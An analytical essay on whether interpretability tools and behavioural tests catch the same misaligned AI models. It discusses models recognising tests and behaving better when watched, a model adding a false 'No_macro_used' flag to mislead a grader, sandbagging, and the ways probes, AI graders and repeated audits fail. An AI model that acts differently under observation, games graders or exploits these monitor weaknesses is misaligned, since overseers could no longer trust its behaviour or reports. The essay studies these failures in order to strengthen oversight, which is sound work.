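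Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research all found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, was much better at recognising tests than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model tended to behave unusually well when it recognised one. The developer Simon Willison quotes the *system card* (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it recognised these scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

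A model that behaves well because it recognises a test must internally represent something that distinguishes the test from real use. It can avoid mentioning this more easily than it can avoid representing it, so auditors can look for that recognition in the model's internals even if its answers are perfect.

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's researchers compared versions of the model from different stages of training to see which features had become more active on prompts that tempt a model to misbehave. One represented fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, misbehaviour became more common. In one scenario, a company had marked some user data "do not use". The model normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

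This doesn't establish that the model was only pretending to be good. Even with the features suppressed, it behaved at least as well as its predecessors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers also ran 100 tempting prompts ten times each on an earlier version, without intervening on the features. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. Anthropic also suggests a more innocent explanation, that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles.

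Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing recognition if the description for any of them referred to a test. In one reply in the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

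They did this for 16 evaluations and treated rates up to 5% as possible noise. Their results allow a rough version of the four-way count:

| Number of evaluations | Spoken recognition above 5% | Spoken recognition at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal recognition above 5% | At most 1 | At least 9 |
| Internal recognition at most 5% | At most 1 | 5 or 6 |

The left column contains only the blackmail test. In seven of the evaluations where the internal rate exceeded 5%, the model never mentioned a test. One was a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, where Anthropic reports internal recognition of a test in 16% of cases. The figure was 26% for a well-known programming benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations.

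Nobody can observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked the readings indirectly. They compared tests with real use. They also made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the readings of recognition stayed the same or fell in every one. Finally, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the readings rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations. These checks make it likely that the readings track recognition, but not that the percentages are accurate.

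Individual texts are much less reliable. The Decoder reports that, of the autoencoder's claims that researchers could check against the input, 64% of those about general topics were correct, but only 24% of those about specific details were.

If a developer finds that a model recognised a test without saying so, a good result may be uninformative, but the developer still doesn't know how the model would behave elsewhere. Researchers can suppress the recognition and repeat the test, but the results are hard to interpret. For Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than it was in the original tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which it would also do with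 real users.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. This awareness of testing had so far had modest effects on its behaviour.

### What internals added to investigations of real misbehaviour

Anthropic has also used internal readings to investigate problems that nobody planted. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the autoencoder's texts described the variable as a way to mislead one.

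A person who read the code could have caught the broken rule and the false label. Examining the model's internals added a probable motive, which matters because a careless mistake and an attempt to fool a grader need different responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same kind of unspoken reasoning in an artificial case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the autoencoder's description of the model's activations to mention a penalty instead, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the description had apparently reflected something that influenced the answer. The effect was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear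 in the public version of the model.

Another investigation examined why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The outputs showed the problem but not its cause. The autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

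In both real cases, people could have noticed the misbehaviour from the output alone. The internal readings mainly helped to explain it, which is useful for fixing a model but doesn't catch dangers that don't show up in behaviour.

### As models write out less of their reasoning

Behavioural testers increasingly rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this reasoning may be becoming a worse source of evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's. Written reasoning can also be hard to follow. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found earlier models using words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" far more often than normal and in unclear senses.

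In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in a set of models and had an AI agent look for them. Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The pattern was similar when the agent also had tools for inspecting the models' internals, so those tools didn't remove the dependence on what the models wrote.

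Readings of a model's internals should become more valuable when the model writes out less of its reasoning. In the example of the 50 planted flaws, if the behavioural tests caught 15 instead of 30 and the audit still caught 40% of the rest, the number of flaws caught only by the audit would rise from 8 to 14. But the number missed by both would rise from 12 to 21, so the developer would still be worse off.

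It also becomes harder to check whether the internal readings are right. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's written replies expressed suspicion of a test more often than the autoencoder's readings did. This was partly because the researchers took readings at only 50 tokens in replies that ran to thousands. If the suspicion took up 50 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 43% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because even the autoencoder's texts for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention a test.

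The researchers found this weakness only because the model had written down its suspicion. If a later model had the same suspicion without writing it down, the autoencoder would miss it just as often, and the low reading would look reassuring. Developers could still test their tools with planted flaws and manipulated prompts, but they would lose one of the few checks that work on a model's natural behaviour.

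### The problems that both methods missed

System cards can list only the problems that at least one method caught, but how well two safeguards work together depends on the problems that every method missed.

An auditor could try to estimate the total number of problems in a model the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If the two catches are independent, the estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. The auditor would treat the problems found by behavioural tests as one catch and those found by examining internals as the other.

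The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, which is what the auditor wants to test. In the example with overlapping failures, the tests catch 30 flaws and the audit catches 20, including 18 that the tests also caught. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33. The two methods have found 32 different flaws, so the auditor would conclude that about one remained, when there would actually be 18 undiscovered flaws.

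Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws, because they then know how many there are. Sheshadri and colleagues publish success rates for each tool on each model, which others could use to estimate how far the failures overlap. Any such comparison should also count false alarms, since an audit that flags every model would never miss a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which investigators looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, set a useful standard. To win outright, the investigators had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each underperforming model and at most 50% to each harmless one, and support every accusation with clear evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify the underperforming models.

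Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Problems found after release would be a more realistic sample. For each one, a developer could check the stored test results and activations and record whether the tests missed it, whether the internal readings missed it, and whether anyone had looked in the right place. Even a few dozen records would begin to show how often both methods fail on the same problem.

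## What else could make the two layers fail together?

Behavioural tests and an audit of internals can miss the same misaligned model even if its concepts haven't changed. Both may react to the same words, or rely on AI models with the same blind spots. A developer can also weaken the audit by how it uses the results, such as by retesting a failed model until it passes.

### Probes that react to words

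A probe reads activations, but activations contain a lot of information about the wording of a prompt. If the harmful examples in a probe's training data share certain words or phrases, the probe can score well by detecting them. It will then miss mostly the same cases as a filter that reads only the text.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that many probes for harmful requests seem to work this way. They trained each probe on harmful questions from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the same datasets, but caught between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95% accurate on familiar datasets.

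To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false positives. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of innocent questions that contained them.

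These experiments may understate how well probes can work. Each probe saw only one harmful dataset, so it could use any habit of phrasing in that dataset as a clue. The researchers also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim showed that this accuracy can drop even when a probe still ranks examples well. Tsatsos's probes clearly outperformed a classifier that saw only the text, so probes can learn more than wording, but a high score on familiar data doesn't show that a particular probe has done so.

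Probes did not consistently improve on larger models. With the same training data, the probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 29% of one unfamiliar collection, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 13%. Greater capability could also make the probe and behavioural tests miss more of the same cases, because a more capable model is probably better at pursuing a harmful aim in polite, ordinary language. Testers looking for alarming text would miss this, and so would a probe that depends on alarming words.

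Developers can check for this by comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only the text, and by testing the probe on pairs of examples that share their wording but differ in meaning. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the models, when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, classified at least 96.5% of those in each dataset correctly. But if developers replaced the probe with that question, they would be relying on the model's own answers, which is the weakness the audit was meant to cover.

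### Explanations that look right

Researchers often judge a feature dictionary by whether its features have clear explanations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this standard on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. To score an explanation, the language model judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

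The scoring method could detect a complete lack of structure. In a control experiment, the researchers represented each input word with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the explanations scored close to chance.

A random network can have readable features because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. A dictionary might contain a feature for "Tuesday", and the explanation "responds to Tuesday" would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than a computation the network has learned. The features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while the features of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

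Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but conclude that a good average score can't establish that they do. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" still needs to know whether it responds to deception or just to words such as "lie" and "trick".

The two layers can fail in the same cases because both can reward what merely looks right. People who grade a model's answers may prefer a persuasive answer to a true one, and auditors may prefer a readable explanation to an accurate one. Both mistakes are most likely where the truth is hard to check, which will happen more often with a very capable model. Weak validation alone doesn't cause this overlap, since a tool may be equally bad on every model.

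The explanation scores also separated trained from random networks less well in the largest models than in the smallest. Auditors can partly address this by running the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting the difference. They can also measure how abstract the features are, and test whether changing a feature alters the model's behaviour in the way its label implies.

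### AI models that check AI models

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model it audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy wrote nonsense when asked to describe an activation, so they first trained both halves on summaries by another Claude model, Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Claude models also judged whether the autoencoder's claims were true and whether auditing agents had found the hidden objective. A blind spot that all these models share could affect every stage of the audit.

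Both layers could miss information that a model uses but can't put into words. For example, a sleeper agent may be unable to name its own trigger even though other tools can detect it, and a reader copied from that model might be unable to name it too. Questioning the model and reading its activations with the autoencoder would then fail for the same reason. The researchers call this speculative and saw no sign that it had limited their audits.

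The shared origin also has advantages. In the auditing game, the autoencoder's own training data did not mention the invented Oxford study, but the autoencoder could still refer to the study because it started as a copy of a model that had learned about it. An autoencoder built from an unrelated model would be more independent but might not have identified the study.

A copy of a dishonest model also needn't be dishonest itself. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, so leaving out a deceptive plan should make the reconstruction worse, at least if the plan noticeably affects the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder may therefore report honestly where the model would not.

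The researchers also checked whether the two halves were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the AI grader that looked for signs of the model recognizing a test, and they agreed with it 97% of the time.

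An obvious way to reduce the dependence is to use another company's model for some of the work. This may help less than one would hope. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes, using a score of the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance.

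Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they are instead both wrong on 5%, they are both right on 85% and agree on 90%. The score is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For questions with more than two options, the score counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

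Researchers compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

AI models also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine showed this pattern even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers to be correct, compared with 67% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yet the Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

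None of these models was labelling features, so the claim that the same thing happens in audits is an inference. But a developer might well use one AI model to grade outputs during training and another to label features afterwards. If neither model can detect a subtle form of manipulation, the grader would reward it and the labeller might call the corresponding feature "friendly tone". Both layers would then miss the manipulation, even though one examined text and the other activations. If models' errors keep converging as the models improve, such shared failures will become more common, and people will also find the errors harder to spot.

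A developer should measure how similar two models' errors are before treating them as independent checks. Goel and colleagues say that choosing a model with a different design may not be enough. Planted flaws are more useful here, because the developer knows the right answer without asking any model.

### Retesting until the model passes

Selection can also make the two layers fail together. An audit normally decides which model a developer releases, and the models that reach it have already passed the behavioural tests. If the developer keeps retesting models that fail, it ends up selecting misaligned models that get past both layers.

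Suppose 20% of the candidates reaching the audit are misaligned, and the audit misses 20% of those and never flags an aligned model. Out of 100 candidates, the 80 aligned ones pass, and so do 4 of the 20 misaligned ones. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are misaligned, or 4.8%.

The other 16 fail the audit. The developer could discard them, but training them a little more and auditing them again is cheaper. Suppose this extra training leaves the misalignment in place, and each new audit has an independent 20% chance of missing it.

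| Tries allowed | Misaligned models that eventually pass | Misaligned share of all passing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 14.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

With five tries, a misaligned model has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing. About 13.4 of the 20 misaligned models therefore pass along with the 80 aligned ones, so 14.4% of the models that pass are misaligned. Each audit still catches 80% of misaligned models, but the process as a whole catches only 33%, even if nobody tries to deceive the audit.

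The calculation assumes that the five tries are independent. If an audit that caught a flaw once would catch it every time, retesting would let nothing more through and the share would stay at 4.8%. Real audits probably fall between these two cases, since further training may change how a flaw appears in the activations without removing it.

Discarding failed models is much safer. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, imagines a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. Similarly, a developer who replaced the 16 failures above with entirely new candidates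 would keep the misaligned share at 4.8%.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that new candidates aren't independent either. They come from the same research community and rely on the same understanding of AI, so each failure is evidence that the developer overestimated its methods.

This can make a large difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer's method is sound and produces misaligned models 5% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is unsound and produces them 80% of the time. The average is still 20% misaligned candidates, and a first candidate that passes has the same 4.8% chance of being misaligned. But if the first candidate fails, the chance that the method is unsound rises from 20% to 80%. A second candidate that passes then has a 27% chance of being misaligned, even if the developer trained it from scratch.

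Developers are probably more tempted to retest as models become more capable. In the reply's scenario, each training run costs $10 billion, and few organisations would discard many of those. A developer can limit the damage by finding out why a model failed before trying again, and by recording how many attempts it made. It could also reserve a second audit for the final candidate. If that audit also missed 20% of misaligned models, independently of the first, it would reduce the 14.4% to about 3.3%. The second audit would lose much of this value if the developer also retested against it.

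### Using the audit's signal in training

Developers can also train a model on readings of its internals, which may make those readings less reliable as a test. They might do this because some kinds of good behaviour are hard to define by outputs alone.

Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, is an example. People would have to check every claim in a long answer to grade it properly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead used features inside the model as the reward, to teach it to correct answers when it was uncertain they were true.

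Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that internals might help specify whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. A grader who sees only the output can't easily reward that difference. Nanda adds that all training uses some imperfect measure of what developers want, and sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Nanda also doesn't think it is settled that interpretability is useful as a test held back from training, since nobody yet has lie detectors that Nanda would trust.

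*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives a way to compare the benefit with the cost. For any method of training,

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In the example with 100 candidates, the odds of alignment before the audit are 4 to 1. Aligned models are five times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so the odds after a pass are 20 to 1, which is the same 4.8% risk. If using the signal in training made the audit completely uninformative, the training would have to cut the share of misaligned candidates from 20% to 4.8% to keep the risk at 4.8%. If the audit still caught half of the misaligned models, a cut to 9.1% would be enough.

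Training a model on the interpretability signal could be worthwhile if it prevented enough misalignment. But the developer would need another way to check whether it had, because a better audit score after such training might only mean that the audit had become worse at detecting misalignment.

Timing may also matter. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a stronger one could fool easily. The reply to MacDermott therefore suggests that a signal might be more useful early in training, while the model's values are still forming, than as a final check. If so, the case for saving the signal for a final check weakens as models become more capable.

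Nanda doubts that leading companies will do this soon, because changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble. A commenter on the post disagreed and estimated that implementing it would take them a few days at most.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using some signals in training and keeping others for evaluation. This protects the developer only if the signals kept for evaluation fail in different cases from those used in training. For example, training on one probe and evaluating with another fitted to the same examples would be a poor choice, because the two have probably learned many of the same cues.

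## How do developers' safety plans use this layer, and what would keep it current?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use interpretability to strengthen other safeguards, and neither relies on it as the main protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI's general statement of its safety approach doesn't mention interpretability, although the company has since invited outside specialists to study its models' internals. All three companies have planned for capabilities to improve fairly smoothly. Even if they are right, they would have to refit and retest their tools for every new model, because a small gain in capability can come with a complete change in a model's internal coordinates.

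### Interpretability in the plans

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's plan for AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company would first try to train a model to have the intended goals. In case that fails, it would also monitor the model and restrict its access, much as it would with an employee it didn't trust. Shah and colleagues list interpretability separately, as an "enabler" that could strengthen both defences.

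Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability would expose misaligned models that pass behavioural tests, show whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its internal reasoning, and give more information to whoever judges its outputs. In April 2025 they thought the field was too young for any of this. Researchers have since made some progress on the first of these by detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so. The most ambitious use would be in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. Developers would understand the model well enough to certify its outputs without trying every input, but Shah and colleagues considered this a long way off.

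OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes several layers of safety training, along with testing, monitoring after release and information security. The company reasons that all the layers would have to fail for an incident to happen, but it doesn't discuss whether one cause could make several fail together. It also looks for safety methods that improve as models become more capable, whereas a probe fitted to last year's model gets worse.

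Anthropic's safety plan is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, which has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the risk reports quantify the risk from all the models it has deployed. The history doesn't mention interpretability, but the reports would be a natural place to record which interpretability tools the company used on each model and when it last validated them.

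How much the policy binds the company is disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was low. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

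### DeepMind's case for gradual progress

Shah and colleagues assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, since AI may speed up research. If the assumption holds, a developer can test its safeguards on each model and fix them before the next one, without having to prepare in advance for arbitrarily capable systems.

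The plan allows for some sudden gains in capability, but a model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. These gains should be rare enough for the developer to deal with each one, and narrow enough that the model's weaknesses elsewhere would probably still stop it from carrying out a complex harmful plan.

Several kinds of evidence support this. Researchers who searched the history of technology found some jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. Another group predicted a language model's average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. But when a third group extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, their predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points, so smooth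 progress can still bring surprises.

Single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a task. If an answer counts only when all ten of its steps are right, raising a model's success on each step from 80% to 95% raises its score from 11% to 60%, although the underlying skill has improved only moderately. Shah and colleagues concede that such jumps are still a concern, because people usually care about the whole answer. They are also a concern for deception, because a model that gets every step of a cover-up right is much more dangerous than one that usually makes a mistake somewhere.

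They also say that a large enough change in how developers build AI would undermine the assumption, and that they would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They mention another problem case, in which someone outside the company finds a way to get much more out of a model already in use. Users would then gain capabilities that nobody had tested for safety, and the developer would have no new model to prompt a fresh audit.

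### OpenAI and Anthropic on sudden gains

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap, and it initially withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 partly as practice for that moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it tries to learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". It accepts that it may be wrong about how progress will unfold, but doesn't say what would make it abandon the gradual view. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

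Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, which added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. But these thresholds depend on what a model can do, and a probe can become outdated without the model crossing any of them.

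Anthropic states its assumption only in passing, in a 2024 note on how well it had followed its own policy. An earlier version of the policy had called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and the company admitted it couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale", but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

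In February 2026 Anthropic described a more definite trigger. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also promised that the company will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would know in time that this had happened.

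### Do the plans assume away a sudden jump?

The charge is unfair to DeepMind, which defends its assumption at length and says what would overturn it. It fits OpenAI's general statement somewhat better, because OpenAI states the assumption openly but gives no trigger for revisiting it. Anthropic falls between the two, with a brief statement and a trigger that leads to more analysis.

A more serious problem is that smooth growth in capability doesn't imply smooth change in a model's internals. If a developer trains its next model from a random start, the new model may be only slightly more capable, yet a probe copied from the old one will do no better than guessing. Conversely, the network that learned clock arithmetic built its new method steadily while its scores on new examples barely moved. Shah and colleagues' evidence about AI consists almost entirely of performance scores, so it can't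 show whether old tools will still work. They do expect AI to develop concepts that people lack, and they give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose intuitive grasp of proteins they say far exceeds any human's.

The assumption also ties capability to inputs such as research effort, but researchers need calendar time to update their tools. If AI doubled a company's effective research effort, capability could stay on trend for that level of effort while the time between models halved. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will also have to take on more of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up too. This seems reasonable, but it works only if developers devote enough of the extra labour to safety and can trust the AI that does it. Faster work won't fix any blind spots that the AI shares with the model it is checking.

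### From full explanations to working monitors

Both DeepMind and Anthropic have recently put less effort into explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on safety problems. The team checks its progress with *proxy tasks*, which are measurable and stand in for a safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where pushing the activations in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

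This change should make tools easier to keep current. Refitting a linear probe takes much less compute than refitting a large feature dictionary, and researchers can repeat a proxy task on each new model to see whether a tool still works. But a proxy task only tests for problems someone has already thought of. One commenter on the post objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. If a new model develops an unfamiliar form of deception, researchers may need the open-ended work that the team has reduced.

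*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. The interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but it now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of real incidents. Anthropic now bases production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

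One reason for the change is that models write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic therefore needs its internal monitors more than before, but they aren't ready to replace monitors that read text.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, monitor training runs and help with debugging. Six people from Apollo Research have four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

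METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. This could provide some of the missing data on joint failures. It would be especially useful if Goodfire read the model's internals in the same run and both organisations recorded what each method missed.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. Three safety researchers the company had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy to hide problems.

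Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. If OpenAI trained models on Goodfire's readings, those readings would be weaker evidence in later audits.

### Maintaining the tools for a new model

The transfer experiments and the developers' own practices suggest a procedure with five steps:

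1. **Refit the tools.** Train new probes on the new model's activations at many layers and tokens, along with a new feature dictionary. Run the old tools beside them for comparison, after converting them if necessary.
2. **Test them on planted flaws.** One team trains copies of the new model to lie, underperform or pursue a hidden goal. Another team, which doesn't know what the flaws are, audits these copies together with some unaltered ones. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar separation between the people who build safeguards against misuse and those who attack them, to reduce shared blind spots.
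3. **Check the alarm threshold as well as the AUC.** Count false alarms on ordinary conversations, reset the threshold, and measure how many known lies the probe catches at the new setting. As Shire and Kim found, an update can halve a probe's detections while barely changing its AUC.
4. **Follow the internals through training.** Save checkpoints, run the same prompts through each one, and look for changes in the features and circuits that matter for safety.
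5. **Hold the model back if validation fails.** Decide in advance what counts as failure, and don't give the model wider access until the tools pass.

The table shows which kinds of change in a model's representations the first four steps can detect. Holding a model back gives researchers time to repair the tools but doesn't detect any changes itself.

| What changes | Refitting | Planted flaws | Threshold check | Checkpoints |
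|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concept's direction rotates or shifts | Yes | Yes | False alarms can reveal a shift; finding a rotation takes known lies | Yes |
| A concept splits, or merges with another | If the examples cover every part | If the flaws cover every part | A merger may raise false alarms; a split shows only if the known lies cover both parts | Often, if researchers track the related features |
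| A concept appears that nobody has labelled | A new dictionary may contain it, but without a label | Only if someone can plant a flaw that uses it | No | Perhaps, as activations that an earlier dictionary can't rebuild |
| A computation moves | Yes, if the search covers its new place | Yes, if the old tool misses the flaws | Only as a fall in the number of lies caught | Yes, if researchers know which steps to look for |
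| The model uses an unchanged representation differently | Only if researchers repeat the circuit analysis | Only if a flaw involves the new use | No | Only if researchers test what the representation does at each checkpoint |

Planted flaws give the most direct check, but a developer would need many of them. If an audit catches all of 20 independent flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the audit would have to catch 59 in a row. Even then, that limit would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

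A new concept is the hardest change to notice. Suppose researchers fit a dictionary at one checkpoint and apply it to the next, where it fails to rebuild 10% of a typical activation's squared length. A new concept then adds a component that the dictionary can't rebuild at all, at right angles to the rest of the activation and 0.3 times as long. On inputs that use the concept, the share the dictionary fails to rebuild rises from 10% to about 17%. But if only 1% of inputs use the concept, the average over all inputs rises to 10.07%. Researchers should therefore examine the inputs that the dictionary rebuilds worst rather than rely on the average. They would still have to work out what the new concept means.

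Researchers could find out when a model starts using an old representation in a new way by repeating an intervention, such as suppressing the model's recognition of tests, at each checkpoint. If suppression has no effect early in training but causes misbehaviour later, the model has probably begun to use that recognition to decide how to behave.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused some internal training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Early checks matter because a model can do damage inside a company before its release.

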